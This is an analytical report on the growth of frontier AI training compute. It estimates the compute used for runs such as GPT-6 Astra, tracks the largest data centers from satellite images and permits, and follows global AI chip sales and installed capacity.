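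Companies sometimes reveal training details by accident. Anthropic made its remark about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a writer who had published an article about the model, and also told the writer that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Willison (2025) posted the writer's note, which adds that Anthropic expected its future models to be much bigger.

Few training compute estimates for 2026 models have appeared. Epoch AI adds major models to its database soon after release, but it can list a model without a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten publications and updates from 4 November to 3 December 2026, on subjects such as chip shipments, Anthropic's spending and a Chinese data center. None is an estimate of a 2026 model's training compute, although Astra came out two months before the first of them.

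Which companies appear as record holders therefore depends partly on how much they disclose. xAI advertised the size of its cluster, while Google said little about the runs behind Gemini. Around the release of Gemini 2.0, Google was offering clusters of 100,000 TPUv6e chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Two such clusters running for three months at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 3 or Grok 4 used. Nobody outside Google knows whether it did such a run. If it did, the known record in early 2025 was too low by a factor of nearly two, though the true record would still have been around the top of the band.

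### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run and said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, gave that number for pre-training specifically. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that no earlier run had used so many GPUs. He declined to give details about the model's size and architecture.

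Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the type of chip when he wrote of about 100,000 or more "Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The number must refer to chips, although PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* took it to mean server racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, while a gigawatt of power at the Texas site runs only about 400,000.

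A Blackwell chip of this kind can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. Suppose OpenAI used exactly 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 35 percent utilisation in 16-bit:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is one and a half times the estimate for Grok 4 but less than half the 4x line for September 2026. The assumptions could easily be wrong, and the result changes a good deal with them:

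| Days | Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the 4x line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 16-bit | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 |
| 100 | 35% | 8-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 |
| 120 | 35% | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 |
| 180 | 35% | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 |
| 180 | 47% | 16-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 |
| 180 | 35% | 8-bit | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 |
| 180 | 50% | 8-bit | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 |

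Astra would fall in the band after a four-month run in 8-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit it would need six months and unusually good utilisation. Even with every assumption favourable, the estimate in the last row is only a little over half the 5x line. Astra could have reached that line only with many more than 100,000 chips.

There is some evidence for a long run. On 12 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was "training right now" at the site in Abilene, Texas, on what might be the world's best model. In *GPT 6*, the commentator Alan Thompson takes this remark to be about GPT-6, and his guess for the pre-training period is about January to July 2026. But Altman may have meant a different model, since Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene.

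Other unknowns could raise or lower the estimate. OpenAI said "more than" 100,000 chips, so the number could be 110,000 or 150,000, and it may not have used them all from start to finish. Post-training adds to the total. Brockman told Stratechery that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, which counts only if it was used for training rather than testing. According to Axios, OpenAI also used other models to help supervise Astra's training, and their compute would not normally count as training compute.

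Parekh relayed a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, which 100,000 chips would perform in about 130 days at 35 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure would put Astra at a little over half the compute projected by the 4x line, close to the slowest growth compatible with the data up to 2024. An estimate between 10²⁷ and 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP seems most plausible, because large developers have been moving to 8-bit training and frontier runs now normally last four to six months, though neither the precision nor the length of Astra's run is known.

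### Claude Mythos, Grok 5 and Gemini 4

Informal outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at about 10²⁷ FLOP and the later Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Both are near the 4x line. Neither estimate began with information about the run. The higher one assumes that Anthropic had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and gave about 300 megawatts of it to pre-training. That would power roughly 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. The rest is the hardware formula with three months of training at 40 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic:

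200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Assuming 16-bit arithmetic would halve the estimate. The assumed share of capacity is a bigger weakness. If every developer is assumed to give a constant share of its chips to its largest run, the estimated size of those runs will grow as fast as capacity, whatever the developers actually did. The Mythos estimates show that Anthropic could have stayed on the trend, but not that it did.

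Mythos Preview's strong performance could have come from extra compute, researchers' work or both, and its scores alone are not enough to determine which. Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores rose about as much in the two months before the model's announcement as in the previous six, but Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its researchers' work.

xAI's Grok 5 was still in training in August 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. It reports that Musk has given a target of about 6 trillion parameters and that a SpaceX filing links the model to the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. R&D World relayed rumours of more than 200,000 Nvidia chips. Neither outlet gives an estimate in FLOP.

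The parameter count gives only a loose estimate of Grok 5's training compute, because xAI has not disclosed how many of the parameters are active. If one in eight is active and xAI trains on 120 tokens for each active parameter, the operations formula gives 6 × 7.5 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10¹³, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If only one in 30 is active, with 240 tokens for each, the estimate falls to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rumoured hardware suggests a much larger run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on 200,000 Blackwell chips and the assumptions of the first Astra calculation. The rumours thus allow a 26-fold range, so conclusions about the trend should not depend on Grok 5 yet.

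For Google's Gemini 4 there appears to be no public estimate at all.

### Slower growth, undisclosed growth or hidden acceleration

The known record may have increased slowly after Grok 4, but the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra are too short to say much when the compute estimates for both models are this uncertain. Growth over that period was 1.4x a year if Astra used 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 4.3x, which is no slowdown, if it used 2.7 × 10²⁷. With the lower estimate for Grok 4, 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is 2.0x to 5.9x. Measured from GPT-3, the two Astra figures give average growth of 3.5x and 4.3x a year, so even the lower one would be only modestly below the earlier trend over six years.

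The growth rate across OpenAI's models alone is also uncertain, because it depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. If Astra used 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training compute grew 5.1x a year between the two models if GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1.7x a year if it used 3.5 × 10²⁶.

In autumn 2025, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that the next pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP was unlikely before 2027, whereas the 4x line reaches that size in April 2026. This forecast is one reason to take a slowdown seriously. Josh You estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs for about three months. OpenAI had started 2025 with around 500,000 GPUs for all its work, so using 200,000 for one run would have left too few for users and experiments.

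Blackwell chips eased that limit. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 of them are equivalent to 250,000 H100s, so Astra had more than the minimum Josh You described. It could have passed 10²⁷ FLOP in a 132-day run at 35 percent utilisation, or in a shorter run using 8-bit arithmetic. If either Astra or Mythos passed 10²⁷ FLOP, growth in 2026 was faster than Epoch AI's analyst had expected, but not faster than the old trend.

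The long wait for a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown, because about 14 months also passed between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3, and growth over that gap was on trend. The count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is also inconclusive. It was three in September 2025, and Epoch AI had projected about 10 by the start of 2026, or 10 a year later if investment stalled. Developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, or outsiders may have lacked the information to count them. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations for the companies that disclose least.

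A hidden acceleration at OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the evidence. If growth had risen from 4.5x to 9x a year at the start of 2025, the largest run would have reached about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026. A run that size would have needed about 310,000 Blackwell chips, even with 180 days of training at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI would hardly have announced "more than 100,000" if it had used three times as many, and according to PC Gamer, Huang spoke of 400,000 as the next step. Astra was therefore almost certainly not on a 9x path. A rise to 6x is harder to rule out, because it implies 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and, on the same generous assumptions, about 155,000 chips.

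OpenAI's statements do not rule out a run of 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at Google, Anthropic or xAI, and cost alone would not have prevented one. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, about $1 billion per 10²⁷ FLOP, such a run would cost about $12 billion, and less on newer chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a company with a similar budget could have paid for the run. But that company would have spent up to a quarter of its compute budget for the year on a single model. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

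The supply of chips doesn't rule out such a run either. In 8-bit arithmetic, 310,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 775,000 H100s. The largest known data center, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The run would have needed about half of that for six months. But for the model to be out by September, a six-month run would have had to start in early 2026, when Colossus 2 may have been smaller.

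## Satellite images and permits: the largest data centers

Large data centers are harder to keep secret than training runs, because satellites can photograph them and local governments publish their permits. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the largest known site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. The leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025. Company-owned systems, however, were by one measure already growing 3.0x a year, so most of the apparent acceleration disappears when the largest site is compared with them.

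### The trend before 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* derived the 2.5x figure by fitting a line to the 16-bit performance of 57 systems that ranked in the top 10 when they began operating. The 90 percent interval is 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Power requirements grew 2.0x a year, and hardware costs grew 1.9x. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power.

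The researchers give three reasons why training compute could grow 4.2x a year over roughly the same period. Training runs became 1.4x longer each year, so the performance of the systems used only had to grow about 3.0x a year. Companies carry out nearly all the largest runs, and the performance of their leading systems grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for those of governments and universities. Developers also moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic, which chips perform faster. When each system is measured using its fastest format, the performance of company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year.

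The researchers also calculated the computing speed each of the largest runs needed, by dividing its training compute by its length and an assumed utilisation of 40 percent. The required speed grew 3.4x a year, and the difference from 3.0x was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Even if the difference is real, the required speed would take about 18 years to catch up.

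The baseline is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. It covers Google especially poorly, since Google rarely publicises where it installs its own chips.

### How to measure a data center from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* usually starts from the cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and most modern AI data centers need so much cooling that the equipment stands outside the building or on its roof. The researchers count the units and their fans in satellite images, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated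 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

The next step is to estimate IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, leaving out cooling:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Permits provide a check because a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this match is becoming less reliable for the largest sites.

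Epoch AI then divides IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of server and network power, to get the number of chips. If the owner has not disclosed the type of chip, the researchers infer it from what the company was buying a quarter earlier. They convert the number of chips to H100e.

Some estimates can skip the cooling step. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes its chip counts from a stock market filing by SpaceX, whose SpaceXAI division now owns xAI's data centers. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, which gives:

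110,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 278,000 H100e

The filing also lists about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings IT power to 239 MW. Satellite images from a month before the cluster started up show 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not work on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed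 instructions for analysing the images, so outsiders can check the arithmetic more easily than the equipment counts.

Rough estimates can be enough to show that a claim is exaggerated. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested, Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI later estimated that the site had 946 MW of IT power in mid-June.

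### The record from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

The largest known site has changed hands often since 2024:

| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
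| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

The June 2026 analysis uses the rows up to May 2026. Epoch AI says it fitted ten past observations, but its published table lists nine. A straight line fitted to those nine on a log scale also gives growth of 3.3x a year.

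The analysis projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e on 1 July. Epoch AI now dates that step to mid-June. Earlier in November, Epoch AI still listed the site at 1.112 million, but it has since raised its estimate to 1.475 million. That is close to the June fit, whose 3.3x trend line puts the late-November record at about 1.4 million.

The ranking depends on whether data centers are measured by power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in early November, lists New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. But Colossus 2 had about a third more computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips do more operations per watt than the Amazon chips at New Carlisle.

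### Is 3.3x an acceleration?

The measurement error is large enough to hide the difference between this growth rate and the earlier ones. Epoch AI assumed that each record was within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity 80 percent of the time, and within three months of the true date. It ran 1,000 simulations, each time altering the estimates at random, picking out the record holders again and fitting a new line. Growth ranged from 2.3x a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1x at the 95th. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. The range includes all the earlier rates, from 2.5x a year for leading systems in general to 3.0x for company-owned systems.

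The record estimates may also be slightly too high. When several sites are close in size, the one that appears largest is likely to be one whose capacity Epoch AI has overestimated. Few known sites were close to the record in 2024, but several were by spring 2026, so this error probably inflates the later records more. It matters less for Colossus 2, which is far ahead of most other sites and has disclosed chip counts.

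The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. Starting from Colossus 1 in September 2024, the earlier growth rates predict the following record for late November 2026:

| Earlier trend | Growth per year | Predicted record (H100e) | Actual record relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 2.5x | 770,000 | 1.9 |
| Company-owned systems, 16-bit | 2.7x | 910,000 | 1.6 |
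| Company-owned systems, fastest format | 3.0x | 1,150,000 | 1.3 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because companies own every site on Epoch AI's list of records and H100e uses 8-bit speed. A gap of 1.3 is no larger than the usual error in a single estimate.

Even this comparison is inexact, because the older study fitted a line to all systems that entered the top 10, while the newer analysis follows only the largest site. In the older study's list of record holders, the record grew only about 2.0x a year from June 2019 to March 2025, and the later growth would look like a clear acceleration from that rate. But comparing record holders is weaker evidence, because government science machines held most of the early records and the dataset probably missed large company systems.

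The periods overlap too. Both datasets include the expansion of Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips, which raised growth at the end of one series and the start of the other. Epoch AI chose to start in August 2024 because its newer data cover the largest sites only from that year, and because it considers the launch of Colossus 1 the point at which the AI investment boom began to deliver finished data centers. A different start changes the result considerably:

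| Starting point | Capacity (H100e) | Growth per year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest cluster, June 2024 | 24,576 | 5.4x |
| Papillion, August 2024 | 80,000 | 3.6x |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.4x |
| Google's three Omaha-area sites combined, November 2024 | 183,000 | 2.8x |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 3.1x |

Meta's cluster was the largest system in the older study's data in mid-2024, and Colossus 1 was four times as large when it opened. Growth therefore looks much faster when measured from just before Colossus 1 opened than from just after. The Meta figure probably understates the largest system at the time, because Epoch AI's newer data show that Google already had 80,000 H100e at Papillion by August.

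The row for Omaha shows how much the definition of a site matters. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center. A wider limit would combine Google's sites at Papillion, Omaha and nearby Council Bluffs, which together had more capacity than Colossus 1 in late 2024. Growth since then would have been 2.8x a year. Analysts also rank the sites differently. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that New Carlisle would be the first site to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

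Power data also suggest a modest increase in growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. The older rate was 2.0x, with an interval of 1.6x to 2.2x. Owners also seem to be adding chips faster than before. Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had about 440,000 in June 2026, which is growth of 2.3x a year, compared with 1.6x earlier. Speed per chip grew 1.7x a year between the two sites, about the same as before. Two sites from one company are thin evidence, but they are consistent with owners spending more per site while chips improve at about the same rate.

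The largest sites have therefore probably grown somewhat faster than leading systems did before 2025. Their growth has lasted more than two years, and adding both Colossus 2 records to the fit raises the growth rate only slightly, to 3.4x. It is unclear whether the sites have grown faster than company-owned systems did earlier.

### The outlook to 2028

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to trend by early 2028, with three projects due to be finished: Google's Goodnight site in October 2027 (2.0 million H100 equivalents), QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 (3.5 million), and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 (3.7 million).

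That forecast now depends mostly on Hyperion. On 30 October 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e, but Epoch AI still expected 3.7 million at Hyperion. Even that would be below the middle of the trend, which reaches about 5.2 million in January 2028. Average growth from Colossus 1 to Hyperion would be 3.0x a year, the same as for company-owned systems before 2025. If Hyperion is late and the record is 2.25 million, average growth would fall to about 2.5x and the apparent acceleration could disappear.

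Delays of a few months are common. In June, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e within days, but the site got there in October. Epoch AI also expected Prometheus to have 1.0 million by 1 October, but the estimate in late November was 770,000. OpenAI's Abilene site reached its projected 1.0 million on time, on 1 November.

Colossus 2 could also break its own record. In August, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.82 million H100e by February 2027, when a third building should be complete. That would keep the record close to the 3.3x line for a few more months, and the lull would come later in 2027.

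SpaceX has much larger plans. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that the company wants to add about 13 GW in 2027, which they consider possible, and has 3.6 GW under construction at several sites. If SpaceX built a large part of the planned capacity in one place, the record could grow faster than Epoch AI expects, but spreading the capacity over many sites would barely affect it.

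Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put the company's planned total for the end of 2026 at nearly 1.44 million GPUs. This total isn't directly comparable to the similar figure of 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2, which measures computing power rather than the number of chips. If all the chips at Colossus 2 are Blackwells, the site had about 584,000 of them in late November. Adding the roughly 230,000 at Colossus 1 gives a little over 800,000 chips, far short of the planned total unless SpaceXAI has many more elsewhere.

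### Sites, clusters and training across several sites

The largest site does not necessarily contain the largest training cluster. Chips training one model must constantly exchange results over a fast network, which may not connect all of a data center's buildings. Several customers may also share a site, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle was the largest site in September 2025, with 300,000 H100 equivalents. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational single cluster at the time, with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. They treated Google separately because it trains across several data centers. Colossus 1's chips are equivalent to about 276,000 H100s, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the site.

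The SpaceX filing lists the first two phases of Colossus 2 as separate clusters of 110,000 chips, each equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. If SpaceXAI ran them separately, its largest cluster in April 2026 was no bigger than Colossus 1 had been the previous autumn, although Colossus 2 as a whole was twice that size. The next phase added at least 220,000 chips, but it is unclear from the filing whether they form one cluster.

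Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, is the best evidence of how much of a site one training run may use. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 250,000 H100 equivalents from late December 2025 until May 2026, which is what 100,000 Blackwell chips provide. Later expansions each added 100,800 chips, and the first phase was probably the same size. If OpenAI trained Astra mainly in early 2026, it used nearly all of the site's chips at the time. By November, the same number of chips made up only about a quarter of Abilene's capacity.

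Developers can therefore train larger models for a while without waiting for a larger site. If OpenAI could link all the chips at Abilene and spare them from other work, a run there in November could have had four times Astra's computing speed. That is roughly one more year of growth on the old trend. After that, site growth of 3.3x a year would be too slow to keep training compute growing 4x to 5x a year, unless runs become longer.

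Training across several sites would loosen that limit. One common approach is to put a copy of the model at each site, train the copies on different data, and regularly combine their updates. The links between sites carry much less data than the network inside one, so developers have to exchange updates less often or lose some time. The older study cites reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers. In its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI said that clusters linking several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

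If multi-site training spreads, a company's total capacity will be a better guide to its largest possible training run than the size of any one site. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had about 769,000 H100e in November, and its sister site in Wisconsin had about 450,000 in May. Linked together, they would have had more capacity than Abilene. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which together have about 1.1 million H100e, but one has Amazon chips and the other Nvidia chips, so a shared run would be harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that power shortages will push developers toward multi-site training, because a single system would need 9 GW by 2030 if the paper's trend continued.

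## Chip sales and company disclosures: installed capacity

If developers can train across several sites, the size of their runs depends on how many chips they can buy or rent, and eventually on how many the world produces. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, much more slowly than in 2023. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total.

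### From revenue to chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so outsiders work it out from revenue:

H100e sold = revenue from a chip ÷ average price × speed relative to an H100

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the company's quarterly data center computing revenue. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then uses managers' remarks on earnings calls to divide the rest among chip models. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about $11 billion worth of its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that they sold for between $33,000 and $42,000 each. At $37,000 each, that is roughly 300,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e, since a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Nvidia's quarters end a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assigns about two-thirds of these chips to the end of 2024 and the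 rest to 2025.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If Huang's numbers are exact, the model undercounts Blackwells by over a million H100e, about a tenth of all the AI computing power sold in 2025 up to then, and growth in 2025 was slightly faster than estimated.

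Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more guesswork. Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its total AI chip revenue, and its managers have said that 65 to 70 percent comes from custom processors. Subtracting about $1 billion that Meta spent leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip from Broadcom's production cost and profit margin. At a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000. Epoch AI uses about $12,000, and a price of $8,000 would imply 50 percent more chips for the same revenue.

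The weakest estimates can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had sold 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based largely on what it knew about Amazon's data centers. Amazon reported 1.4 million in February 2026. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose figures for one 2024 chip range from 200,000 to 450,000. Neither company sells enough chips to change the world total much, and the Amazon error was less than 4 percent of that total.

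A constant error would not affect the growth rate. If Nvidia's prices were always 20 percent lower than Epoch AI assumes, every quarter's count would rise by 25 percent. Changes in coverage matter more. Epoch AI has counted AMD, Huawei and Amazon only since 2024, which makes growth around then look too fast. The notes to Epoch AI's sales data put the three companies' combined share at under 10 percent in early 2024, but in the data themselves, from January 2026, it is about a quarter of the computing power sold.

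### The surge of 2023 and the slower growth since

That January 2026 data set gives these quarterly sales:

| Quarter | Nvidia (H100e) | Growth per year | All tracked designers (H100e) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | | 91,000 | |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8x | 534,000 | 5.9x |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238,000 | 2.8x | 1,903,000 | 3.6x |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.4x | 3,892,000 | 2.6x |

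The last row converts three quarters of growth to an annual rate. Nvidia's column is the better guide to 2024 because the added companies inflate the other column.

The two published baselines also measure different things. The first, 2.3x a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips, is growth in Epoch AI's estimate of installed capacity. Epoch AI also presents the second, 3.3x a year since 2022 for all major designers, as growth in total capacity, but fitted it to quarterly sales, so it is the growth rate of additions to capacity. Its 90 percent interval, 2.7x to 4.1x, is wide for such smooth data. A line fitted to only the complete quarters gives about 3.9x. Including the last quarter of 2025, when the data covered only part of the sales, lowers this to about 3.4x, so the published figure may be too low.

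In October 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that additions to global AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100.

The surge therefore came before both reasoning models and the US policy shift. Sales of computing power have grown less than half as fast since 2024 as they did in 2023. The surge appears somewhat later in the older Nvidia series, where installed capacity grew only 1.7x in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023 and 2.7x in the year after. Even in that series, most of the surge came before the first reasoning model.

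The further slowdown since 2024, which was not statistically significant, may reflect only the timing of new chips. Computing power sold tends to jump when a faster generation of chips arrives. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from about 791,000 to 681,000, but its first 201,000 Blackwells added as much computing power as 508,000 H100s. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, had brought in no revenue by the end of Nvidia's July 2026 quarter. A lull in growth just before Rubin's release would look like a slowdown until Rubin sales appeared in the data.

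By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose 65 percent, to about 800,000, and the average chip was more powerful.

TPU sales doubled in one quarter but grew only about 2.5x over the year, from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, according to the January data. The world's additions grew at the same yearly rate. The doubling followed a weak second quarter of 2026, when sales were only 1.6 times their level a year before. If the world's additions stayed on their 2.5x trend, the world bought nearly 10 million H100e in the third quarter, about ten times Broadcom's increase of a million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that the TPU shipments helped produce the 2.5x rate, so the shipments are not separate evidence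 of faster growth.

Broadcom's revenue has grown more quickly. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the company's third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221 percent in a year. That figure includes networking equipment and chips for other customers. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, the company expects AI revenue to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double again in 2028. Chips become roughly 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a doubling of revenue would buy about 2.6 times as much computing power. Broadcom's outlook therefore implies growth in computing power close to the present trend.

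Faster growth would need more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip improves about 1.6x a year, which leaves another 1.6x or so to come from manufacturing volume. The scarce inputs are high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. The four companies can no longer get much more memory or packaging by outbidding other buyers, so suppliers have to build new plants, which takes time.

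### How the installed total follows sales

The installed total can grow faster than sales for several years, even when sales growth is steady or slowing. Its growth factor in any year is

1 + additions during the year ÷ total at the start of the year

Installed capacity roughly tripled in 2025, as 13.3 million H100 equivalents were added to the 6.7 million already installed. Epoch AI estimates that annual additions grew more slowly, to 2.7 times those of 2024.

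Suppose that additions A have grown by the same factor g for many years. The total is then

A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g ÷ (g − 1)

With g at 2.5, the total is 1.67 times the latest year's additions, and both grow 2.5x a year. At the end of 2025 the total was only 1.5 times the year's additions, because sales had grown so quickly in 2023 and 2024 that few older chips existed. Until the ratio reaches 1.67, the total must grow faster than sales:

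| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Total at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.7x | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33 | 2.5x | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83 | 2.5x | 136 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208 | 2.5x | 344 | 2.5x |

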